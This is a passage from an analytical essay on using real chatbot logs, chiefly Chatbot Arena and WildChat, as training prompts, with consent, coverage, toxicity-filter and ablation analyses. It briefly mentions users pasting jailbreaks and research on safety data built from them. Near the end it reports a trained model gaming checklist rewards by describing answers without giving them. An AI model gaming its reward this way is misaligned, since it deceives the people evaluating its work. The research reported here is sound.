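Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI received about 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from various developers shared 29.7%. A developer can also collect more data by entering more models. When the team tried this with Cohere's models, the company's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

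The operators disputed an early figure of 8.8% for open models, saying that it left out models such as Llama and that the true share was 40.9%. In the paper's later estimates, open-weight and fully open-source models together have 38.6%, so little of that disagreement remains. In LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025), the operators explained that they show the best models more often because visitors want to use them. This is sensible for a popular website, but it gives the most new prompts to developers that are already ahead.

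Singh and colleagues think developers are probably using this data, but their figures show only which developers could have used it. Arena now has a written policy of giving developers conversation data to help improve the unreleased models it tests, and developers may test several variants before release.

### Serving users and fitting visitors

A higher score on Arena prompts could mean that a model has become more useful to people in general, or that it has adapted to one site's visitors. The reinforcement learning objective helps to separate these explanations. Let $D_A$ be the mix of prompts on the Arena and $r_A$ the judgement of its voters. Let $D_U$ and $r_U$ be the equivalents for users of a developer's product. The model's average score is $J_A$ on the Arena and $J_U$ among the product's users.

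Arena data helps a developer raise $J_A$. How much $J_U$ also rises depends on how similar the two groups' requests are, how well the improvement generalises, and whether the groups prefer the same answers. Learning to write a letter in the tone a visitor asks for should raise both scores. Memorising the number of r's in "strawberry" raises $J_A$ but doesn't help a tenant trying to recover a deposit.

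The requests do differ. Arena visitors tend to be developers, who like puzzles and mathematics problems, and the site's limit on prompt length excludes most long documents. Singh and colleagues point to a released sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions are about *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer.

Preferences can differ as well. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the site, and it ranked highly. The operators then said Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse on the site. Meta had fitted the entry to $r_A$, and people who downloaded the ordinary model did not get the one that voters had liked.

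MMLU is a poor way to tell whether Singh and colleagues' models improved for other users. It tests academic knowledge, and a model can get better at writing letters without knowing more chemistry. MMLU scores also didn't fall steadily as the share of Arena data grew. The model with 30% Arena data lost 2.1 points, while the one with 70% lost only 0.6. A better test would use prompts from a different group of real users and let those users judge the answers.

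Compared with training on a popular instruction dataset, training on *VisionArena*, a collection of 230,000 Arena conversations about images, raised a model's score by 17 points on MMMU, an academic benchmark, and by 46 points on a test of human preferences. The MMMU gain is further evidence that Arena data can teach a model more than how to please the site's users, although the comparison depends on how good the other dataset was.

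Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, distinguishes training on a test's actual questions, which is cheating, from training on the task the test measures. If the goal is to please people, learning from as many of their preferences as possible is a legitimate way to improve. But some developers can do this far more than others, which is unfair, so Dominguez-Olmedo proposes releasing all the Arena's data. Every developer would then have the same prompts to train on, but the prompts would still come from people who visit a website to compare chatbots.

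## WildChat: free access in exchange for the conversation

WildChat's users mostly had something they wanted a chatbot to do, whereas many Arena visitors typed prompts to find out which chatbot handled them better. Between April 2023 and May 2024, researchers from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities ran two free chatbots on Hugging Face, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. They logged the conversations and later published them. Zhao and colleagues mention that the GPT-4 chatbot had no traffic from July to October 2023 because the budget had run short.

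The prompts in the two datasets reflect their different purposes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M as shorter, with more edge cases and poorly defined tasks, and the conversations in WildChat as longer, with more detailed instructions. User messages average 296 tokens in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although a few very long messages raise WildChat's average.

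### What users agreed to

Users didn't need an account. They first saw a consent screen, which said that the researchers might collect their messages, the chatbot's responses and technical details about their device and connection. The researchers could use this data for research, to improve the service and to develop products. They could also publish it or share it with third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. Anyone who accepted then saw a pop-up with one sentence, "I agree that my data may be published or shared," and had to click again to open the chat window.

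This opt-in rule is clearer than OpenAI's Playground notice because nobody could reach the chatbot without agreeing twice to publication. Agreement was still a condition of use, as on the Arena. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, accepts that the pop-up was clear but says that analysing the data still poses many ethical questions. One difficulty is that users agree before typing anything. The tenant with the withheld deposit would have had to decide about publication before knowing what the conversation would reveal about the landlord.

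People may also behave differently when they know that others will read what they write. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observer effect and counts it among WildChat's main limitations. Anonymity could have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. It's impossible to tell from the logs which effect was stronger, and this probably depends on the subject. Someone may be willing to share an anonymous sex scene but not a question about their own divorce.

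The first full release contains 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, from 204,736 IP addresses. They include 2,639,415 turns, each a user's message and the chatbot's response. The team held back another 14,743 conversations for WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, so its questions are not in the public training data. Software removed personal details, though such tools miss some.

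The team also replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that is always the same for a given address but doesn't reveal it. Developers can use the hashes to limit how much one heavy user contributes, as OpenAI did with its customers. They can't do this with LMSYS-Chat-1M because, as *RAW* (2026) notes, it was released without the user identifiers and timestamps that WildChat includes.

### Unclear, mixed and wandering prompts

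Zhao and colleagues read some of the prompts and found several habits that are rare in tidy instruction datasets. Many users left out what they wanted. One wrote only that they were buying a junkyard car that hadn't run since 1975. A good response might ask what the person needs, or guess that they want to know what to check first, but a model trained only on complete instructions has had little training in either.

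Other users switched languages mid-sentence. One asked in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", using the English word. Some changed the subject mid-conversation. One asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then asked for a PHP web page for splitting a bill.

That last conversation is awkward to turn into training prompts. A developer who keeps only opening messages gets the question about depression but loses the request for web page code. Unrolling the conversation keeps both, but the code request then comes with a remark about depression, and the model has to learn whether to mention it again. About 41% of WildChat's conversations have more than one turn, so the choice between these methods affects a large part of the pool.

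### The release of 2025

The chatbots kept running after the first release, and the collection grew into WildChat-4.8M, which covers conversations up to July 2025. Karnam and colleagues count 4,743,336 conversations in it, with 7,847,456 turns from 2,641,054 users, whom they identify by IP address. Nearly 95% of these users have just one conversation.

Free access to GPT-4 attracted people who wanted a free API as well as people who wanted to chat, and much of the growth seems to have come from scripts. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, searched the public version for templates, meaning 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations make up 39% of the dataset. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a playful chatbot for a group on the gaming platform Blockman Go. Another asks the model to decide, as a recruiter would,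 whether a text is a job description.

The traffic was also concentrated in a small share of IP addresses. To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses linked to many conversations or to several countries, states or languages. This removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but about a fifth of the conversations (677,000).

Developers can thin out repeated templates as the InstructGPT team did with its customers' templates, by comparing the openings of prompts and keeping a few of each. Otherwise, about one in sixteen draws from the pool would train the model to act as the Blockman Go chatbot. Most of the common templates arrived in bursts after September 2024, so the earlier conversations need less cleaning, but they are also the most dated.

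### The coverage test

Zhao and colleagues claimed that WildChat had the most diverse prompts of the corpora they compared. To test this, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2 7B on the opening messages of one corpus, $A$, and measured how well it predicted those of another, $B$. The model learned to predict prompts rather than responses, which are the target in ordinary SFT.

The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Averaged over tokens, it is

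$$\text{NLL}(A \to B) = -\frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{x \in B}\sum_{t} \log \pi_A(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_A$ is the model trained on $A$ and $N_B$ is the number of tokens in $B$'s prompts. A score of 2 means that the model gave each actual next token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. A lower score means that $B$'s prompts surprised the model less, and so that $A$ probably contained similar ones.

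The other corpora were LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, Open Assistant (written by volunteers), Dolly (written by experts) and Alpaca (written by a model). The WildChat model predicted ShareGPT and Open Assistant better than any other model except the one trained on the corpus being predicted, and it came close to the best scores on Alpaca and Dolly. The team used an early version of WildChat, with conversations up to September 2023.

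This is decent evidence that WildChat contains most of the *common* kinds of prompt in the other corpora. It is much weaker evidence about rare kinds, because the score is an average. Suppose one prompt in a thousand in $B$ is about domestic violence, all prompts are equally long, and the model predicts these prompts worse by 2 per token. The overall score rises by only 0.002, so a corpus could lack the subject completely and still get a very good score.

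The corpora also differ in size, which complicates the comparison. Each model trained on 70% of its corpus, and Zhao and colleagues report no step to equalise the amounts. Dolly has only 15,011 conversations, so the WildChat model probably trained on many times more prompts than the Dolly model. Some of its advantage may come from having more training data on how people type.

The larger problem is the choice of $B$. The test measures how well WildChat covers five other datasets, which have gaps of their own. If none of them contains many requests from pensioners, a corpus without pensioners would score about as well as one with them. A model may also predict a request perfectly and still be unable to answer it.

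The team also turned 10,000 opening prompts from each corpus into vectors and plotted them in two dimensions. WildChat's points overlapped almost completely with those of every other corpus and extended beyond them. The plots agree with the NLL scores but add little evidence, because reducing the vectors to two dimensions distorts the distances between them.

### WildLlama

To show that the logs could train a chatbot, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on WildChat's conversations up to 16 July 2023, including the responses. The resulting model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on MT-bench, above Vicuna 7B (6.13) and Meta's Llama-2 Chat (6.26) but below GPT-3.5 (7.94), which had written many of the responses WildLlama was trained on.

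WildLlama won 31% of direct comparisons with Vicuna, tied 49% and lost 20%. The team used Vicuna's training settings, so the comparison between the two sets of logs is reasonably fair, but it doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses. WildLlama also had more GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 output to copy from, collected when both models were well ahead of open ones. The result mattered in 2023 because it showed that unedited public logs could match the best open recipe of that size. Later open recipes mostly used WildChat for its prompts.

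### Who is missing

The chatbots drew Hugging Face's technical audience and visitors from several Reddit forums where people had shared links. Zhao and colleagues warn that members of those forums may be over-represented. The Allen Institute for AI says on the project's website that the technical audience tilts the conversations towards subjects such as code.

In the first analysis, a classifier put 61.9% of the English opening prompts in a sample of 1,000 conversations under "assisting or creative writing". Analysis and explanation made up 13.6%, coding 6.7%, factual questions 6.3% and mathematics 6.1%.

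*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides a natural comparison for WildChat. It classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations and found that writing fell from 36% of use in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, and practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, stayed at about 29%. Computer programming made up 4.2%.

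WildChat does seem to have far too much writing, but its categories don't match those used by Chatterji and colleagues. Its "assisting" category could include advice that they would file under practical guidance, and WildChat's first release ended before their data began. Their sample also excludes deleted conversations and people who opted out of training, gave their age as under 18, or weren't logged in.

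Hicke and Tomlinson avoid mismatched categories by running the same classifier on both WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The figures below are for light users, who were active on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
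| Food and drink | 2.6% | 0.9% |

WildChat does have too much code, as others had warned, and its surplus of fiction is even larger. It has too few of the domestic questions that ordinary users ask. Even its occasional users resemble Copilot's most active users more than Copilot's light users, so Hicke and Tomlinson advise caution in training or testing models on the dataset. But some of the difference in subjects must come from Copilot being attached to a search engine, since about half to three fifths of its tasks were simple look-ups.

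WildChat's balance between English and other languages is close to ChatGPT's, but the most common other languages differ. English accounts for 53% of WildChat's turns, against 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 92% in ShareGPT. On ChatGPT, more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The leading languages there after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whereas in WildChat they are Chinese, at 13%, and Russian, at 12%. Spanish accounts for less than 3% of WildChat's turns.

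About 30% of WildChat's users had IP addresses in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, likely because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia. The free chatbots let these users get around that restriction as well as save money. A developer who samples from WildChat without adjusting the mix of languages would give Russian more than four times the influence of Spanish.

WildChat also lacks long relationships with a chatbot. Karnam and colleagues asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI, using their rights under European data protection law, and donate them for research. They compared these with the histories of 300 of WildChat's most persistent users. Both groups had more than 400 conversations per person, but the donors averaged 6.0 turns per conversation and the WildChat users 2.6. The donors' most common subjects were health and finance. The donors are hardly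 typical users either, since the study paid them and required at least 100 conversations. Still, because the team asked for the histories afterwards, the donors had written most of their messages without expecting a researcher to see them. But the team promised to keep the histories private and delete them within three years of the project's end, so they can't replace WildChat as a public source of prompts.

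OpenAI has measured something close to how much all this matters for a current model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. They had the model write the next response in old conversations and counted the bad responses. They did this for three GPT-5 models, first with recent ChatGPT traffic and then with 100,000 conversations from WildChat.

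Error here is the factor by which a forecast missed, in either direction. Forecasts from recent traffic missed by a factor of 1.75 on average, and forecasts from WildChat by 2.44. If a fault actually appeared in 100 of every 100,000 responses, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 41 or 244. WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

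These are forecasts of faults, not training results, and Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. But the experiment does measure how much the corpus differs from real traffic. Three-year-old prompts from an unusual group of people still resemble what ChatGPT users ask closely enough to be useful, though recent traffic is clearly better.

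### What agents need from a prompt

WildChat's users typed text and got text back, but people now use AI for more than that. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analysing and finding images and other media accounted for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages in the second quarter of 2026. Many people also hand whole jobs to agents, models that can run software and edit files. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had made at least one request that would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

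OpenAI warns that even its own ChatGPT usage figures, *Signals individual data*, probably understate technical and business use. They leave out Codex and business accounts. The low share of programming in *How People Use ChatGPT* may partly reflect programmers moving to other tools.

The gap matters for alignment because an agent can do things that a chatbot can only describe. If a user asks about deleting old backups, a chatbot can explain how, but an agent with access to the disk might find a folder that could still be in use and have to decide whether to stop and ask. Nothing in WildChat puts a model in that position. Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in the alignment data for Claude 4.

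Newer collections record agents at work. *SWE-chat* (2026) gathers sessions from programmers who install a logging tool and work on public code. By September 2026 it had more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine tool calls per prompt. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers about 50 times as many code repositories. Both add more data on software work, but they don't supply the missing questions about cars and cooking.

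Agent logs are also harder to reuse. A new model can usually answer an old chat prompt because the text contains everything it needs, but it can't fix a failing test without the code. When Williams and colleagues replayed their coworkers' Codex sessions, they had a second model imitate the results of the agent's tool calls, then had another model try to tell the real sessions from the imitations. At first, that model mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

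An agentic version of WildChat would therefore have to publish much of the user's working environment along with the prompt. Users could agree to that in a pop-up, but the files often belong to an employer or a client.

### What the toxicity filters catch

WildChat also has more of the material developers tend to discard than any other public corpus. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity filters over it, OpenAI's moderation tool and an open classifier called Detoxify. The two often flagged different turns, so the number a developer loses depends heavily on the filtering rule. The counts below are each flag rate multiplied by the corpus's 2,639,415 turns.

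| A user turn is removed if | Share of user turns | Turns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify flags it | 8.12% | about 214,000 |
| OpenAI's tool flags it | 6.05% | about 160,000 |
| Either flags it | 10.46% | about 276,000 |
| Both flag it | 3.73% | about 98,000 |

The "either" rule removes nearly three times as many turns as the "both" rule, a difference of about 178,000 turns that only one tool flagged. The team checked some of these by hand and judged most of them toxic, so a developer who requires both tools to agree will leave many toxic turns in the pool.

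Some toxic turns must have escaped both tools, and the overlap gives a rough idea of how many. OpenAI's tool flagged 46% of the turns that Detoxify flagged. If it also catches 46% of all toxic turns, then the 6.05% it flagged implies a true rate of

$$\frac{0.0605 \times 0.0812}{0.0373} \approx 13.2\%,$$

which would mean that both tools missed about 70,000 turns. The estimate assumes that the tools make their mistakes independently and never flag anything harmless. Neither is quite true. Shared blind spots would push the real figure up, and false alarms would push it down.

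The share of turns Detoxify flagged also depends partly on the cut-off the team chose. Detoxify scores each text from 0 to 1, and the team counted anything above 0.1 as toxic. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer turns and changed every row of the table except the second.

On its own, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.53% in Open Assistant, 0.16% in ShareGPT, and almost none in Dolly and Alpaca. People who write prompts for a dataset, like those who posted their chats on ShareGPT, evidently leave out a kind of chatbot use that appears when every conversation is logged. Anonymity may exaggerate how common this use is in WildChat. The true rate on commercial products is hard to know, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that companies may count erotic conversations under broad categories such as content creation when they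 publish usage figures.

Zhao and colleagues report that 88.5% of the user turns flagged by OpenAI's tool were sexual. Their breakdown by category suggests an even higher share, with sexual content in 5.93% of turns, violence in 0.79%, harassment in 0.70%, hate in 0.14% and self-harm in 0.05%. Across the whole corpus, that is about 1,300 self-harm turns, which a filter meant to keep pornography out of the training data also removes.

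The toxicity filter has a larger effect on the 2025 release. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version includes only conversations that weren't flagged as toxic. Hicke and Tomlinson's figures imply that this version started with about 3.2 million conversations, while Karnam and colleagues count 4.74 million in all. If toxicity is the only difference, the filter removed about a third.

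That is more than the earlier rates can explain. In the first release, the two tools together flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of responses. At the later release's average of 1.65 turns per conversation, those rates would affect 28% of conversations if no conversation had two flagged messages, and fewer otherwise. Later traffic was probably more toxic, or the filter was stricter. Either way, a developer who downloads the public version accepts someone else's decision about what it covers.

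### What to do with flagged prompts

The usual approach is to drop explicit or adversarial conversations, which is sensible for some research. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which looks for failures that users don't complain about, excludes WildChat conversations with either label before sampling. Developers also have other reasons to drop them. Some sexual material is illegal to keep, reading the rest is unpleasant, and a model that behaves well in general may handle such requests well without training on them.

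That last argument is weakest for the 1,300 self-harm turns, because without them the model's responses to people in danger would be based on training from everyday requests, such as those for recipes and cover letters.

A second option is to keep every flagged prompt in the pool and write a new response to each. The old responses are unsuitable because some were toxic themselves. In April and May 2023, OpenAI's models produced toxic responses at a higher rate than users wrote toxic messages. The obvious replacement is a polite refusal, which takes little work because the same text fits every prompt.

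But a refusal is the wrong response to many flagged prompts. Someone who writes that they want to die needs a reply that takes them seriously. Other flagged prompts are harmless and only look toxic to the classifier. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied such errors in *ToxicChat*, a set of about 10,000 real prompts to the Vicuna demo, labeled by human annotators. Classifiers trained on existing toxicity datasets, which come largely from social media, did poorly on it. An insult on a forum contains rude words, but a request to a chatbot for help with stalking an ex-partner can be courteous, and a crime novelist's draft may be full of threats.

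If one in ten of the turns flagged under the "either" rule were harmless, a developer who attached refusals to all of them would teach the model to refuse about 28,000 reasonable requests. The model would learn to react to the words that set off the classifier. This over-refusal most affects nurses, novelists and others whose work involves grim subjects.

Another drawback of keeping flagged prompts in their natural proportions is that most of the effort of writing careful responses would go into erotica. WildChat has more than a hundred sexual turns for every one about self-harm, and a random sample of 10,000 turns that OpenAI's tool flagged would include only about 80 on self-harm.

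The third option, setting flagged prompts aside as a separate pool for safety training, solves this. The developer can include all 1,300 self-harm turns and a few thousand of the sexual ones, and have people read them. At a minute each, one person could read the self-harm turns in about 22 hours.

A pool of only flagged prompts has its own bias, because a model could do well on it by refusing everything. It also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Some WildChat users tried to trick the chatbots into ignoring their restrictions. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) used such attempts from real chat logs to build a synthetic safety training set, and included harmless look-alikes so that a model would learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

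Setting prompts aside takes more work than the other two options, since someone has to decide what a good response is for each kind of request. For the sexual material, a developer might reasonably decide that a small sample is enough and drop the rest. There are so few prompts about self-harm and threats that the extra work is a poor reason to leave them out.

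## Tülu 3 and later open recipes: real prompts tested against synthetic ones

The Allen Institute for AI, which helped build WildChat, also trains language models and publishes their training data and many experiments on it. Companies rarely publish either, so these models provide the best evidence of how real prompts perform as part of a full training recipe. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their own models from scratch, including a Think version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

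Both recipes combine real prompts with many more synthetic ones. The Tülu 3 team made some of its synthetic prompts by giving GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asking for a coding or mathematics problem to match each one. Without such descriptions, a model that writes thousands of prompts tends to repeat itself. These persona prompts made up about 30% of Tülu 3's SFT set, and WildChat prompts made up 11%.

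### How many real prompts each stage uses

The table counts the WildChat prompts in the smaller Tülu model (8 billion parameters) and the smaller Olmo Think model (7 billion).

| Stage | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 100,000 of 939,344 (11%) | 83,054 of 2,268,468 (4%) |
| Preference tuning | 27,999 of 271,409 (10%) | 40,701 of 200,000 (20%) |
| RL | 0 of 29,946 | 7,129 of 104,869 (7%) |

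The true numbers are probably a little higher, because both recipes also reuse prompts from earlier mixtures that contain some WildChat. Olmo's 4% is low partly because the team repeated many math problems up to 16 times with different solutions. For its 70-billion-parameter model, the Tülu team chose a preference mix with 110,782 WildChat prompts, a third of the total.

Tülu 3 used no WildChat prompts in RL because it rewarded the model only when a program could confirm that the response was right. The tenant's request for a letter that is "not too angry" has no correct answer to check against. Half of the RL prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half contained checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs.

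Ettinger and colleagues used such requests in RL by having another model, Qwen3 32B, score open-ended responses from 0 to 1. They used 18,761 WildChat prompts this way for the Instruct version of Olmo, which answers without visible reasoning. It isn't clear how much this improved chat performance. When the team extended the 32-billion-parameter Think model's RL run from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's score on IFBench, a test of following constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. General chat made up only about a fifth of the RL prompts.

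### Who writes the responses

Tülu 3 is an exception to the usual practice of discarding logged responses. For SFT, Lambert and colleagues kept WildChat's original responses but used only conversations with GPT-4, the better of the two chatbots. This left 241,307 conversations, from which they took 100,000. They removed empty responses, and they removed responses that mentioned a model or its developer so that Tülu would not learn to identify itself as ChatGPT.

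For preference tuning, Tülu 3 generated new responses. Four models, drawn at random from a larger group, answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred response, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Some pairs included a response from Tülu 3's own SFT model, and adding this on-policy data improved the results.

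Olmo 3 Think had to be trained on responses that include reasoning. WildChat's responses don't, so DeepSeek R1 generated new ones for SFT. For preference tuning, Qwen3 32B generated every preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues had found that training their model to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses at this stage made it worse, but that pairing the same responses with bad ones improved it, because DPO trains on the difference between the two.

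### Choosing and cleaning the prompts

Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT on legal grounds, since its users had not agreed to let anyone train a model on their conversations or publish them as a dataset. They used WildChat instead, because its users had accepted consent screens.

The team then searched the prompts for test questions. It broke each text into overlapping runs of eight tokens and counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in runs shared with a single training example. This catches a mathematics problem with changed numbers but can miss a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried comparing vectors that represent meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question on a similar subject.

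The Tülu 3 team removed 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations because they overlapped with its safety tests. The overlap probably arose because people paste well-known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, into chatbots, and researchers collect the same jailbreaks for their tests. Removing these prompts makes the safety scores more trustworthy, but it also removes a few real attacks that the model could have learned from.

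Ettinger and colleagues also filtered WildChat by subject for Olmo 3. They removed requests the model couldn't fulfil, such as those for images, and thinned out bare greetings. After reading the model's answers to a set of test questions, they judged that the filtering had improved its behaviour.

Role-play needed a separate filter before RL. In an early set of 57,819 general prompts, four characters from the visual novel *Doki Doki Literature Club* each appeared between 957 and 1,284 times. The team limited every character to ten appearances. Like OpenAI's cap on prompts per customer, this makes the pool more varied but less representative of real users, some of whom do want fan fiction about those characters.

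### Removing WildChat from Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues measured WildChat's contribution by repeating the SFT stage of the 8-billion-parameter model without it. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | What it measures | With WildChat | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended chat | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| IFEval | Following checkable constraints | 72.8 | 70.1 |
| BigBenchHard | Reasoning | 67.9 | 65.6 |
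| DROP | Reading with simple calculation | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 29.3 | 28.9 |
| HumanEval | Code | 86.2 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval+ | Code, with stricter checks | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Safety | Average of six tests | 93.1 | 95.2 |
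| Average | | 60.1 | 58.9 |

Most of the benefit is in chat, where the score falls by a relative 40%. The drop in the overall average is small but probably real, since five training runs that differed only in random seed averaged between 59.8 and 60.1.

Safety *improved* without WildChat. Perhaps some of GPT-4's logged responses complied with requests that the safety tests expect a model to refuse, or removing 100,000 ordinary conversations may have given the dedicated safety examples more weight. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that adding real conversations doesn't automatically make a model safer.

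The experiment removed GPT-4's responses along with the prompts and replaced neither, so it measures only what the 100,000 real conversations added compared with having none. The same number of synthetic chats might have added as much. When the team removed the persona prompts in a similar test, IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6 while AlpacaEval rose slightly to 13.5, so the two kinds of prompt affected different skills in this recipe.

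The comparison also covers only SFT. Preference tuning later raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, and might have made up for some of the loss from leaving out WildChat. The evidence that WildChat helps is weaker for preference tuning. Adding WildChat prompts already used in SFT raised one mix's average score from 61.83 to 62.27, but also adding unused ones lowered it to 61.55. Lambert and colleagues conclude that WildChat generally helped at this stage, though changes this small could be noise.

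They found a clearer benefit from having more distinct prompts. When they expanded a preference dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing the existing responses to each prompt in more ways, scores didn't improve on average, whereas adding new prompts improved several scores. This is a good argument for using large logs, provided that the developer removes the duplicates, but it equally supports using a synthetic generator that doesn't repeat itself.

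### WildChat against persona prompts in Olmo 3

The Olmo team came closer to a direct comparison. It used 100,000 reasoning examples as a base, added up to 100,000 examples from one other source at a time, and trained a separate model on each mixture. One added source combined WildChat with the smaller, volunteer-written Open Assistant collection. Another, Persona IF, consisted of synthetic prompts with checkable constraints.

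| Test | Base only | With WildChat and Open Assistant | With Persona IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 19.0 | 38.5 | 34.2 |
| IFEval | 35.7 | 48.8 | 70.4 |
| MMLU | 52.4 | 58.3 | 64.1 |
| BigBenchHard | 48.7 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 31.0 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 21.0 | 25.8 | 25.1 |
| MATH | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 28.7 | 25.0 |
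| MBPP (code) | 34.7 | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| Average | 39.2 | 44.2 | 45.9 |

Persona IF has the higher average only because of IFEval. The Tülu team designed the original persona prompts around the 25 types of constraint in that test, and the Olmo team made its version the same way. Without IFEval, the averages are 43.6 for the real prompts and 42.9 for the synthetic ones.

AlpacaEval favours the real prompts, since its questions resemble real chat. With AlpacaEval also left out, the scores are 44.3 and 44.1, which is a tie. Each set of prompts did best on the test that most resembled it, so a developer could make either set win by choosing the tests.

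This comparison uses roughly equal numbers of examples, but the responses came from different models. DeepSeek R1 answered the WildChat prompts, and QwQ-32B answered the persona prompts. The team kept only the persona answers that a program had confirmed met the constraints, and this filtering may account for some of Persona IF's lead on IFEval. The synthetic prompts still improved chat performance, raising AlpacaEval by 15 points, though they contained no real conversations.

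### One set of prompts, several kinds of feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of how much results can vary when the prompts stay the same, because it uses WildChat as the only source of prompts for several training methods. The researchers removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns, and made checklists for 130,000 instructions.

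Their method addresses a problem with general reward models, which have to infer what matters in each response. For the tenant's letter, a checklist might cover whether the response is a letter, requests the deposit and has a calm tone. To create the checklist, four small models first answer the prompt, with varying success. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways a response could fail and gives each item $k$ a weight $w_k$ from 0 to 100.

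The model being trained writes two responses to each prompt. The larger model scores each response on each item from 0 to 100, and does so 25 times to average out its inconsistency. If a program can check the item, its verdict counts for half of that item's score. The response's total is the weighted average

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k(x,y)$ is the score on item $k$. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and used them for DPO with the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

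At first, the trained model sometimes learned to satisfy a checklist by describing the requested answer instead of giving it. The researchers therefore added one requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly and in a suitable style.

They compared checklists with other ways of using WildChat prompts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, InFoBench measures the share of a prompt's requirements that a response meets, and FollowBench measures how often a response meets all of them. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general chat.

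| Training method | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Imitating the larger model | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO, larger model as judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| DPO, checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

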